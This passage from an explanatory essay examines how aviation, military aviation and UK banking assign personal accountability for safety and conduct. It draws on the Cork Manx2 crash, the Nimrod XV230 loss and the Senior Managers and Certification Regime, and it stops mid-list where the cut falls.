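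An airline also needs the regulator's approval before it changes its lines of responsibility and accountability, under the CAA's *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*. According to EASA's answer from 2014, this procedure replaced an older one in which regulators accepted each post holder, and a new accountable manager is an obvious case for prior approval. The CAA's *Information Notice IN-2016/039* (2016) lists the same change among those that need approval at training organisations. For a new safety manager or nominated person, an airline need only give 20 days' notice under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*. A regulator can use the approval process to check whether a new accountable manager will really control the budget before she takes over.

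### From airlines to manufacturers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that its member states are supposed to write into their own law. In its safety management standards, Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, ICAO calls the post the accountable executive, and the United States uses the same term. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required scheduled airlines to introduce a safety management system with a single accountable executive at the top. Such a system is an organised way to find hazards, control them and check that the controls work.

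The American definition is more explicit about the executive's power. Under the current rule, *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* in the eCFR, the accountable executive must have final authority over the company's certified operations and control the money and staff they require. She keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety performance, signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the results and orders action where they are poor. The company must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, so an investigator should be able to find out who was entitled to accept a particular risk.

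The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the rule to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours and the main manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers. The National Business Aviation Association, a trade body, counted almost 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air-tour providers that the change would cover (NBAA, 2024). Most existing businesses have until 28 May 2027 to comply. Airports come under a separate rule, the eCFR's *§ 139.402 Components of Airport Safety Management System*, which requires them to identify an accountable executive as part of their safety systems.

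Some of the newly covered operators consist of one pilot who does everything. The FAA still requires the pilot to be the accountable executive, but it waives the requirements to communicate the safety policy within the organisation and to set up a confidential reporting system. Responsibility cannot be spread among several people when there is only one, so most of the usual requirements would be pointless.

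The extension to manufacturers filled a more serious gap. Previously, an American airline that flew the Boeing 737 MAX had to have an accountable executive under Part 5, but the company that designed and built the aircraft did not. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA's rule drew partly on an international technical review of the aircraft's flight control system. In December 2020, Congress ordered the agency to extend the requirements to manufacturers that hold both the design and production certificates for a product. The deadline is in 2027, almost six and a half years after the law.

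### Who controlled Manx2 flight 7100

A company can hold the certificate and have all the required posts while somebody else runs the flights. On 10 February 2011, Manx2 flight 7100 from Belfast crashed at Cork, Ireland, on its third attempt to land in fog. Six of the twelve people aboard died, including both pilots, according to the Irish Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU) report *Accident* (2014). The passengers had bought their tickets from Manx2, an Isle of Man company that advertised and branded the service but was not an airline.

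Four businesses were involved in the flight, but only Flightline, a small Spanish company, held an air operator certificate. The table draws on *Divided Responsibility* (Werfelman, 2014) and *SW4, Cork Ireland, 2011*, which both summarise the Irish investigation.

| Business | Formal role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A Spanish bank | Owner of the aircraft | Leased it to Air Lada |
| Air Lada | Subleased the aircraft to Flightline | Employed the pilots, drew up their rosters and was to pay for maintenance |
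| Flightline | Certificate holder, responsible for the whole operation | Trained and checked the pilots, but did not always know who was flying |
| Manx2 | Ticket seller | Sold the seats under its own brand and housed the person who made the rosters |

The division affected which pilots flew. The co-pilot originally on the roster wanted a change of duty, so he asked Air Lada's operations manager, whom he described as "the person responsible". Nobody told Flightline about the change. The replacement had flown 19 hours for the company and had not completed a required check flight. He flew with a man who had been a captain for four days. Neither pilot had received the prescribed rest.

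At Cork the pilots twice descended below 200 feet, the height at which they had to see the runway or climb away, and abandoned both approaches at about 100 feet or less. While circling, they discussed the weather at Kerry, a nearby airport with visibility of more than ten kilometres, but they tried Cork again. On the third approach they lost control just as they began to climb. The investigators named the loss of control as the probable cause. They also listed the pairing of the pilots, their fatigue, the captain's inadequate training and poor oversight by both Flightline and the Spanish regulator.

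EU-OPS, the European rules then in force, already required a certificate holder like Flightline to have an accountable manager. Whoever held the post could not do the job, because Air Lada chose the crews and was to pay for the maintenance, and Flightline had no contract or contact with Manx2, the firm selling the service. Punishing that manager for the rosters alone would have made him something like a liability sink. But Flightline had agreed to put the aircraft on its certificate, had trained the captain, and could have refused to take part unless it controlled the rosters. An accountable manager who lends out a certificate without keeping control of the flights is at fault for that decision, even if he never hears about a particular crew.

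Manx2 told the investigators that it did not want the regulatory complexity and crewing problems of holding its own certificate. Instead it could, in effect, hire another company's. From 2006 it sold seats on Air Lada's aircraft under the certificate of another Spanish company, Eurocontinental Air. That arrangement ended in 2009, when the British authorities suspended Eurocontinental's permit over safety concerns. In 2010 the same aircraft was flying for Manx2 again under Flightline's certificate. The suspension had removed the company that formally answered for safety, but Manx2 and Air Lada, the two businesses behind the service, had found another.

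The Spanish regulator told the investigators that it did not know of Air Lada, which was outside its remit as an ordinary commercial company, or that the aircraft was flying from the Isle of Man under its new certificate. But it did know that the aircraft had previously flown from there for the same ticket seller. The British and Irish regulators could make spot checks on the ground but had to leave the oversight of a Spanish operator to Spain.

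The Irish investigators asked the European Commission to bar ticket sellers from exercising operational control. Their correspondence, in the AAIU's *Safety Recommendation IRLD2014006* (2014), shows how hard it is to close such a gap by defining what a ticket seller may do. The Commission replied that EU law already confined ticket sellers to selling tickets. It called the case very specific, noted that Manx2 was based outside the EU, and wondered whether existing rules had been broken or not enforced. The investigators answered that the service was so complex that it had undermined the purpose of the law. The Commission refused a second time, and the investigators closed the file.

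Both were partly right. The Commission was right about enforcement, because the rules already put Flightline in charge and that had not been enough. But the Spanish regulator could hardly enforce the rules against an arrangement it did not know about. It proposed a better remedy than either side did, requiring each operator to declare which organisations ultimately decide the schedule, the routes and the crew roster. A regulator could compare this declaration with the name on the certificate, and an inspector could test it in an afternoon by asking a few pilots whom they call to swap a shift.

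### Protecting people who report

The accountable manager can act only on hazards she knows about, and Leveson's examples show how fear of punishment can stop people from reporting them. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and other aviation staff to report events that could endanger an aircraft, and forbids their employers to penalise them for what they report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

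Under EASA's guidance for training organisations, the accountable manager also has to endorse the organisation's promise not to blame anyone for reporting something that would otherwise have gone undetected. Because of that condition, a mechanic who reports leaving a tool in an engine has a clear claim to protection only if nobody else would have found it. If an inspector was going to open the engine the next morning, the mechanic has to rely on the regulation or on his employer's good sense.

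Protecting the person who reports is compatible with holding the person who receives the report accountable. Once the mechanic's report reaches the accountable manager, she can no longer plead ignorance, and she has the money to do something about it. The mechanic has done his duty by telling her. If she were punished merely for receiving many reports, she could reduce the number by making reporting unpleasant, and the system would break down. Leaving a serious report unanswered should count against her, as should running a company in which no reports arrive.

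The accountable executive still has considerable influence over the staff who report hazards. In the United States, the safety policy she signs must contain the rules for reporting hazards and define the behaviour that can lead to discipline, so the person who answers for safety also approves the line between an honest mistake and an offence. The FAA requires a confidential reporting system that staff can use without fear of reprisal. Companies that hold both the design and production certificates for a product must also send the FAA a summary of the confidential reports every six months. These summaries give the regulator some chance of noticing a problem that an accountable executive would prefer to keep inside the company.

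Accident investigators work under a similar separation. The AAIU said in a statement published by Murphy (2014) that its sole objective was to prevent accidents and that its reports did not apportion blame or liability. At Cork, someone looking for a culprit could easily have stopped at the two dead pilots, who had descended below the permitted height three times but had the least authority of anyone involved over the rosters, the training and the choice of business model. Because the investigators looked beyond the pilots, their recommendations went to Flightline, three European and Spanish authorities, and ICAO.

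### What aviation's safety record can prove

Flying on a large airline is very safe, but we cannot tell from the long fall in accidents how much accountable managers contributed. The role was introduced amid other changes that made flying safer, including more reliable engines, instruments that warn of approaching ground, better simulators and lessons from decades of accident reports.

The FAA based its 2024 extension on recommendations from accident investigators, industry committees and the 737 MAX review, not on a trial. It argued that companies are best placed to prevent accidents because they are closest to the hazards. This is reasonable, but it describes how a safety management system ought to work, and some exist mostly on paper. After a helicopter crashed at Calabasas, California, in January 2020, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents,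 found that the operator had a safety management system but no documented policy and no evaluations of whether its safety measures worked. Counting the companies with a system would therefore be a poor way to measure the effect of these systems, though one case cannot establish how common the problem is.

Researchers could do better by using the American timetable, because airlines came under the rule years before charter operators. They could compare accident rates before and after each group's deadline, but this would take many years because fatal accidents are rare. If a group of operators had ten fatal accidents a year and the rule prevented a quarter of them, the expected improvement would be 2.5 accidents a year, while chance alone would move the yearly total up or down by about three. If accidents occur independently, it would take about eleven years of records on each side of the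 deadline before the improvement was twice the size of the typical chance variation. Even then, researchers would have measured the effect of the whole safety management system, because the rule introduces the accountable executive, the audits and the reporting scheme together.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying smaller outcomes, such as how long companies take to fix a reported hazard and whether they fix hazards as readily when the fix is expensive as when it is cheap. If control of money matters as much as the regulators believe, companies whose accountable manager really controls the budget should be noticeably quicker than others to make the expensive fixes. The number of reports is a less useful measure, because a rise could mean that the operation has become more dangerous or that staff have become less afraid to speak up.

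## Duty holders in British military aviation after the loss of Nimrod XV230

After the reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 was lost to a fire over Afghanistan in 2006, the Ministry of Defence made the officers who command flying personally answerable for the risk to life. An officer had already been formally responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness before the accident, so the reformers had to do more than name someone. A military commander can also have less control than an airline's accountable manager, who can cancel a weekend of flights to wait for a part. The commander may be under orders to fly, and another branch of the ministry often controls the money for repairs.

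### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand province. Haddon-Cave (2013) described its loss in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry. Within 90 seconds of taking on fuel from a tanker, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from further back. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar, but they could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage without automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people aboard died.

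An RAF board of inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed section of a hot-air duct. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The Ministry of Defence then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine how it had assured itself that the aircraft was safe, and who was responsible for any failures. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that design changes from the 1960s onwards had made it possible for fuel to touch pipes at 400 degrees, and that by the 1980s leaks had become so familiar that they no longer caused alarm.

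### A safety case that missed the fire

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Nimrod's safety case was the best opportunity to find the fault in time. Work on it ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

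BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, which were to identify and assess the hazards. It left 40% of the hazards "open", many with only a vague recommendation of further work, and 30% "unclassified". The two groups overlap, since hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the hot-air duct, was in both. The percentages come from the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

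BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004 with the ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression of having finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. Either the project team or QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports. According to *The Nimrod Review*, QinetiQ approved the work without reading them. The project team also signed it off, then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as tolerable.

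The project team had the original manufacturer do the analysis and a separate company, QinetiQ, advise on it, so the team could easily believe that somebody competent had checked the aircraft. QinetiQ trusted a manufacturer that was assessing its own aircraft. Everyone involved was inclined to assume that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", as Parallel Project Training quotes the review, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This resembled the Milstar loss, where each group thought another had tested the software, except that QinetiQ had the specific job of giving independent advice.

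In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

### A named officer with nobody above him

Senior officers had delegated airworthiness authority by letter to the project team's leader, Group Captain George Baber. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, Haddon-Cave explains why this was not enough. The government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998 began years of reorganisation and savings. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the ministry's aircraft, had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped full airworthiness audits. It also removed the two-star officers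 (the rank of an air vice-marshal) from the chain of delegation above Baber, who told the review that he felt "abandoned".

Meanwhile Baber's team had to support two wars with 30-year-old aircraft and keep those aircraft flying past their planned retirement because the replacement was late. Someone described his job as "awesome". A former senior officer told the review that getting ahead had once depended on airworthiness, but that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget". Baber's responsibility would count as overloaded in Sommerville's classification of flawed responsibilities.

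In July 1998, a team the RAF had sent to examine the Nimrod fleet warned of too few staff, declining experience and a growing conflict between resources and demands. It called for "highly attentive management". Notes of a meeting that September describe these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

Haddon-Cave described a dilution of responsibility and accountability. There were so many committees, rules and reorganisations that it was hard to tell who answered for what. Control of budgets had also moved away from the people who knew the aircraft best.

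### Criticising ten people in public

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people, five at the ministry, three at BAE and two at QinetiQ, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. They included Baber, his colleague Wing Commander Michael Eagles, and the two officers who ran the logistics organisation between 1999 and 2004, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger. Criticising individuals was unusual, since civil accident investigators don't apportion blame.

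In *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a retired ministry official attacks the decision to name individuals. He argues that the people named had no right of reply and that Haddon-Cave disregarded evidence of systemic failures going back to the mid-1980s. By starting its account in 1998, he says, the review blamed those who served afterwards and praised their predecessors.

The complaint about dates has some merit. The airworthiness team that reported in July 1998 endorsed the findings of surveys from the previous two years, so the shortage of people cannot have begun with a defence review published that summer. The complaint about fairness is harder to settle. Haddon-Cave interviewed Baber and quoted his explanation, but an interview does not necessarily give someone the chance to contest a finding. The review also had no statutory powers, and the House of Commons ordered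 its report to be printed, which protects it from libel claims.

The naming of individuals can also be defended. The ministry had explicitly asked where responsibility lay, and an inquiry that sat on its premises with some of its staff could easily have blamed only "the system". The microbiologist Hugh Pennington, reviewing the report for the London Review of Books, took the naming as proof of its independence. Naming individuals also meets Thompson's complaint about the September 2001 commission, since officials who take over a post like Baber's can now read what his failures were. Haddon-Cave did not single out the people nearest the accident. He warned in his speech against blaming "the guy with the screwdriver", and most of those he identified were managers or senior officers.

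Haddon-Cave accepted that cuts and reorganisation partly explained the failures of Baber and Eagles, but he did not think they excused them. That is fair where the duty was as definite as checking a safety case before signing it. It is less clearly fair to Cowan and Pledger, whom he held particularly responsible for the effects of changes that began before Cowan took office and continued after Pledger left. Judging them depends on how much they could have resisted those changes, which is much harder to establish than whether somebody read a report.

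### What a duty holder accepts

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to regulate military flying independently of the people who carry it out. The MAA's *RA 1020* now makes a chain of duty holders responsible for the flying itself.

| Level | Who holds it | What they answer for | To whom |
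|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | The head of each service, automatically | An effective safety management system with enough resources, and trained and equipped people | The Secretary of State for Defence |
| Operating | A two-star officer | Safe operation, continuing airworthiness and maintenance of the aircraft in their area; owns the safety case for each type | The senior duty holder |
| Delivery | Usually the commander of an air station | The same matters within a smaller area | The operating duty holder |

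The head of the service appoints the operating and delivery duty holders by name, and they formally accept their responsibilities. The MAA must endorse each appointment, based on evidence that the person is qualified. Appointees must have experience of supervising flying, a requirement that the regulation attributes directly to Haddon-Cave's review. In civil aviation, by contrast, an airline's accountable manager must control the money but need not know much about aircraft.

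The duty holder chain runs alongside the ordinary chain of command. Under the regulation, commanders are not to direct or try to influence a duty holder's safety decisions. Commanders keep their own legal duty of care, so appointing a duty holder does not relieve others of responsibility.

The duty holder must ensure that the risk to life is both "as low as reasonably practicable" and "tolerable". Under British safety law, a risk meets the first test when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a fleet of aircraft, each with a crew of 14, has ten years of service left and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing an aircraft to a fire. The expected loss is 0.001 × 10 × 14, or 0.14 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing the hazard is worth £280,000. A duty holder should therefore insist on a heat shield that removes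 it for £200,000 across the whole fleet. At £1 million, the shield would cost more than three times the benefit, which may still not be grossly disproportionate, but at £50 million it clearly would be.

Tolerability concerns whether anyone should have to bear the remaining risk. If the chance of a fire were one in ten each year and no shield could be made at a sensible price, the risk might be as low as reasonably practicable and still far too high. Engineers and experienced flyers advise the duty holder on both questions, but she decides how much risk to accept.

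The project team and its contractors produced the Nimrod's safety case, and the people who passed the rating of hazard H73 between them were trying to finish a document. Under the present rules, an operating duty holder owns the safety case and will answer for the deaths if it is wrong, which gives her a strong reason to ask how many hazards remain open. She could still fail to ask, particularly if the document is long and everyone around her believes the aircraft is safe.

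### Refusing the risk without controlling the money

Suppose the commander of an air station learns that fuel may be leaking near a hot duct and that her budget cannot cover a proper repair. She can go directly to the operating duty holder, who can go directly to the head of the service. If another branch of the ministry proposes to delay the repair, she records her objection in the annual budget process and in the safety case. The objection must stay visible, including to the MAA, until somebody resolves it. Only a named officer or official of at least two-star rank may overrule her, and there must be a formal record of the decision.

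Even then, the official who refused the money cannot make her accept the risk. He may have the final say over the repair, but if she cannot show that the risk passes both tests, she has to stop routine flying. This gives her considerable power for someone with a limited budget, but using it may harm her career, and the regulation cannot entirely prevent that. If promotion depends on keeping aircraft available, she is in the same position as the company manager in the volunteer's dilemma.

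In a war, the officer commanding an operation may send aircraft beyond the limits the duty holder has set. He must be prepared to justify this afterwards. Only in the most exceptional cases should it last more than 72 hours before the duty holder extends the limits or the activity stops. The duty holder's accountability ends where the commander's order takes the aircraft outside those limits. If the two seriously disagree, either can take the matter up to the Chief of the Defence Staff. XV230 was on a routine mission, so its crash in a war zone would not in itself have moved responsibility for the leak to the operational commander.

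A more basic problem is that duty holders have "no authority over the standards" of airworthiness and maintenance, according to *NAA 15/26* (2015), a notice from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA amended the regulation in June 2015 for this reason, wanting duty holders to answer mainly for safe operation. Within weeks it restored the old wording through *NAA 15/31* (2015) because it had not consulted properly on the change. It did not dispute its earlier reasoning in that notice.

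The current text still makes duty holders accountable for continuing airworthiness and maintenance, though it partly deals with the problem. Where an approved maintenance organisation does the work, the duty holder must oversee it but need not answer for every detail of the work. A separate authority answers personally for the airworthiness of the aircraft's design. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1032* also makes duty holders' suppliers responsible for actively supporting them. These arrangements are sensible, but they create more boundaries between duties, and a hazard like H73 involves design, maintenance and operation at once.

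Issue 13 of the regulation, dated 29 November 2024, was still in force in May 2026, according to the web page for the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1020* (2014). The authority classed the changes in Issue 13 as minor in its *Notice of Authorized Amendment* (2024), although they include revisions to the passage on overruled objections.

### Three accidents involving the Red Arrows

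An early test of duty holders' power to stop flying came in August 2011, when a Hawk jet from the Red Arrows, the RAF's aerobatic team, crashed. The Military Aviation Authority (2011) reported that the operating duty holder paused all Hawk operations, including the team's displays, before anybody knew the cause. The decision must have been unwelcome, since it publicly grounded a famous display team in summer.

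Less than three months later, on 8 November, Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham was doing pre-flight checks at RAF Scampton when his ejection seat fired. His main parachute did not open, and he died. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2014) describes the firing as inadvertent. The safety pin in the seat's handle did not prevent it, according to AIN's *Martin-Baker Criticized By Red Arrows Accident Inquest* (2014).

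The coroner criticised Martin-Baker, the seat's manufacturer, for a "serious failure of communication". IMechE reported that the company knew that overtightening certain nuts and bolts could stop the parachute from deploying, and Forces News reported that it had failed to warn the RAF. Irwin Mitchell's *Military Lawyers Call For Lessons To Be Learned* reports that the company later pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence and paid a fine of £1.1 million. A duty holder had recently shown that he would ground the Hawk, but he could not do so over a danger that the manufacturer had kept from him.

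The manufacturer's silence doesn't fully excuse the RAF, which the coroner also criticised. He called the safety pins "useless", a weakness the RAF could in principle have found by testing a seat. He recommended that Martin-Baker set up a process for sending urgent safety information, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Representing Family Of Red Arrows Pilot Welcome Recommendations*. That would give the duty holder better information but no new power.

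The third accident raises the question of resources. On 20 March 2018, a Red Arrows pilot took off from RAF Valley in Wales with an engineer, Corporal Jonathan Bayliss, in the rear seat to get used to flying in the Hawk. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Hawk T Mk1A XX204* (2019) describes how the pilot practised an engine failure, circled back towards the runway and banked steeply as the aircraft lost height. At about 345 feet he applied full power to climb away, but the aircraft hit the ground less than five seconds later. The pilot ejected just before the impact, but Bayliss did not eject and was killed.

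The inquiry identified undermanning, fatigue and lack of training as factors, according to Forces News' *Fatigue And Lack Of Training Behind Red Arrows Crash*. A duty holder should not need a manufacturer to tell him about any of these. If a team has too few people, he can cut its training flights or displays until the work fits the staff. Having a duty holder had evidently not ensured that the team had enough people. He was not necessarily at fault, because he may have asked for more staff and been overruled. An investigator could find out from budget records of any objections and who overruled them, which is a good reason to insist on keeping those records.

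The Ministry of Defence has made the Defence Safety Authority, which now includes the MAA, both the regulator of safety across defence and the investigator of defence accidents, jobs that Britain separates in civil aviation. If the Hawk panel found a conflict of interest with the authority that had convened its inquiry, its terms of reference required it to pause and take advice from its legal adviser and from the Defence Safety Authority's director general, who was the convening authority. The MAA endorses every operating and delivery duty holder, so a panel that thought one of them unfit for the post would have to criticise a decision made within the organisation to which it reports.

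## How the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns responsibility

Four years after Haddon-Cave reported on the Nimrod, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards described a similar loss of responsibility in British banks. Parliament had set up this committee of MPs and peers in July 2012, after the scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that several banks had rigged. The Commission's report led to the SM&CR. Under the aviation regimes, an airline has one accountable manager at the top, but the SM&CR requires a bank to divide its important duties among several senior managers and show that it has left none out.

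### Ignorance and collective decisions

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing banking for good* (2013), put the peak cash cost of rescuing British banks at £133 billion, more than £2,000 per person in the country. Banks had also sold payment protection insurance (PPI) on a huge scale, often to borrowers it did not suit. Most of the executives in charge at the time told the Commission they had not known what was going on. Those who could not claim ignorance said everyone had been party to the decision. The Commission called the second answer the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

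Lord McFall, a member of the Commission, later gave the House of Lords an example, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill* (2015). A trader at the Swiss bank UBS had lost more than $2 billion, and four of the bank's executives told the Commission they had found out from the Bloomberg news service.

Andrew Tyrie, the Commission's chairman, said senior figures had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013). The Commission suspected that some had stayed ignorant on purpose because they knew nobody would punish them for what they could not see. Thompson would not excuse an executive who chose not to know. But to punish her, a regulator has to establish what she should have known, which is difficult if nobody has written down what her job was.

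The banks' system of checks made this worse. Many used "three lines of defence", in which the business managed its own risks, risk and compliance staff oversaw it, and internal auditors checked both. The Commission thought this had created a false sense of security, because it blurred responsibilities and people in the second and third lines often lacked the status to challenge those making the money. The Nimrod's project team had a similar arrangement with BAE and QinetiQ, which also let each party rely on the others.

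The Commission concluded that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". It proposed that banks assign every key responsibility to a particular senior person, who would formally accept it and keep it even if a committee made the decisions.

### Why the Approved Persons Regime failed

Under the earlier Approved Persons Regime, banks and other financial firms needed approval from the Financial Services Authority before anyone could fill certain important posts. In 2013 two new regulators took over this work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

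The Commission called the old regime "a complex and confused mess". Regulators mainly checked people when they took up a post and supervised them little afterwards. The regime also did not define people's duties adequately, so a regulator could approve a director without finding out what he would be responsible for. Many approved people did not really make senior decisions. Many of those involved in the LIBOR scandal had never needed approval and could not be punished effectively.

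HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) estimated that about 340 banks and large investment firms had 35,000 approved people under the old regime, or roughly a hundred each. The Treasury expected the same firms to have 3,100 senior managers under the new regime, about nine each. This smaller number lets regulators examine each person much more carefully.

The grounds for discipline also favoured executives who kept away from the details. A regulator could act against an approved person who had personally broken its principles of conduct, or who was "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach of the rules. An executive who did not know about a breach was not knowingly concerned in it. The regulator could still argue that his ignorance fell below the expected standard, but only if it knew what he was supposed to oversee.

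The Commission considered less drastic reforms. Some bankers wanted a professional body to set and enforce standards, but the Commission thought an effective one might take a generation to build. The government had proposed a presumption that directors of failed banks should not hold such a post again. The Commission replied that this would discourage good directors from joining a struggling bank and encourage powerful people to avoid the title of director. The presumption would also probably not have applied to the rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the sale of PPI or the rigging of LIBOR, since few banks in serious trouble formally fail.

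### Tracing one duty through a bank

Suppose Tamar Bank, an invented lender with 2,000 staff, updates the software that charges fees to customers who miss a mortgage payment. The update overcharges 4,000 of them by £60 each. The engineers installed the software the mortgage team had asked for, and the mortgage team assumed the engineers had tested it. The call centre refunded everyone who complained but didn't ask why so many people were complaining, and the compliance department was busy with savings accounts that year. Under the old regime, each department could blame another, and the executives could say nobody had told them about the problem.

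The SM&CR begins with a list of senior management functions, the posts that the regulators consider most important, such as chief executive, finance director, chief risk officer and chairman. Anyone else with overall responsibility for one of the bank's activities normally counts as a senior manager too. Anna Reid, Tamar's head of retail banking, is a senior manager because she runs the mortgage business. Non-executive directors usually count only if they chair the board or one of its main committees.

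Before Reid takes up the post, Tamar must satisfy itself that she is suitable and apply to the regulators for approval. They can refuse or approve her with conditions. The Commission wanted conditions for cases such as a candidate still needing to acquire a particular skill.

The bank must then give its senior managers a set of responsibilities that regulators prescribe because every bank needs someone to handle them. These include running the SM&CR within the bank and overseeing its whistleblowing arrangements. Many cut across departments, so without a list they could easily be left unassigned. The bank must also make sure that somebody has overall responsibility for each of its ordinary activities, including mortgages.

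Tamar files a statement of responsibilities with the application, setting out what Reid will answer for, and must file a new one if her duties change significantly. Her statement covers mortgages, "including the treatment of customers in arrears and the fees they pay". If it listed only "retail strategy", she could argue that she was not responsible for the software.

Tamar must also keep a responsibilities map, which describes how the whole bank is managed and how the senior managers' duties fit together without gaps. A regulator can lay all the statements side by side and look for duties that managers have negotiated away. It may also find overlaps. The chief operating officer answers for Tamar's computer systems and Reid answers for arrears fees, so both could appear to be responsible for software that calculates those fees. A careful bank would settle this before anything went wrong:

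| Work on arrears fees | Who does it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the fees and specify how to calculate them | Mortgage team | Head of retail banking |
| Install and test the software | Engineers | Chief operating officer |
| Record complaints and report unusual numbers | Call centre | Chief operating officer |
| Check whether the other departments follow the rules | Compliance staff | Head of compliance |
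| Make sure that customers pay only what they owe | All of them | Head of retail banking |

The last row, the overall duty that Leveson insists somebody must hold, matters most. Without it, four departments could each do one of the other four jobs in the table adequately while customers still paid too much.

Duties can also be overlooked when people change jobs. The Commission proposed that every departing senior manager prepare a certificate explaining how she had exercised her responsibilities and what her successor should know. Under the regulators' rules, a bank must take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information she needs, including about unresolved problems. If Reid's predecessor wrote in a note to her that the fee software had miscalculated twice before, Reid cannot claim that the third error was a surprise.

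The certification part of the regime covers people who are not senior managers but could seriously harm the bank or its customers, such as a trader or a mortgage adviser. The bank, rather than the regulators, must certify that they are fit for their jobs when it appoints them and at least once a year afterwards. The Treasury expected certification to cover about 32,000 people at the banks and large investment firms. The Commission wanted banks to judge their own staff because it thought banks had come to treat standards as the regulator's job. The government has since consulted on removing certification from the Act and giving regulators more freedom to decide its form, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

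Finally, conduct rules apply to almost everyone at the bank except support staff such as cleaners and receptionists. They require people to act with integrity, use due skill and care, and be open with the regulators. An engineer at Tamar who hid a failed test would therefore have broken a rule himself, even though Reid is responsible for the fees. Parliament originally required banks to report every known or suspected breach of these rules by any employee. In 2015 the Treasury proposed removing this requirement because large banks would have had to build expensive systems to comply.

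### Sharing and delegating

If two people could each hold half of a responsibility, a bank could recreate the old problem. The Commission would have allowed sharing only where a responsibility came with a general office, such as membership of the board. The regulators' rules are slightly more flexible. A bank should normally give each responsibility to one person, but two people can share it for a good reason, such as a job share. If Reid works from Monday to Wednesday and a colleague works the rest of the week, each of them answers for the whole responsibility. Reid cannot escape blame for the overcharging just because the update happened on a Thursday, though the days she worked would affect what anyone could reasonably expect her to do about it.

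Delegation is much more common. Reid asks the head of the arrears team to test a sample of the fees each month. She still answers for the result, and she must choose someone competent, give him enough time and check that he is doing the work. A regulator may later want evidence of those checks.

Committee decisions cause more difficulty. Suppose Reid asks for a £300,000 testing system and the executive committee votes to delay it for a year. Under the SM&CR she remains responsible for the fees, whereas previously the answer would have been that the committee decided. She should therefore record her objection and find another way to protect customers, perhaps by having staff check 200 accounts by hand after each update. An RAF duty holder who was refused funding could stop routine flying. Reid may be able to suspend the fees, but if the committee controls those too, the bank has given her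 a responsibility without the authority to meet it.

The Commission saw this danger and wanted formal responsibilities to match "the realities of power and influence within a bank". It also proposed that anyone a senior person reported to in a UK-based organisation should also be a senior person. This would have exposed an arrangement like the one behind the Cork crash, where the company responsible for the flights did not employ the people running them. But it would not have covered a foreign bank's London executive taking orders from New York.

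### What the regulator must prove

The power to discipline people comes from section 66 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Section 66A says when someone is guilty of misconduct for the FCA's purposes, and section 66B does the same for the PRA. Two of the grounds resemble the old regime, since a regulator can act against someone who broke a conduct rule or was knowingly concerned in the bank's breach of its obligations. The SM&CR adds a ground that applies only to senior managers and does not depend on what they knew. For this the regulator must prove that:

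- the person was a senior manager of the bank at the time;
- the bank broke a regulatory requirement, or continued to break one;
- the senior manager was responsible for managing the activities in which this happened; and
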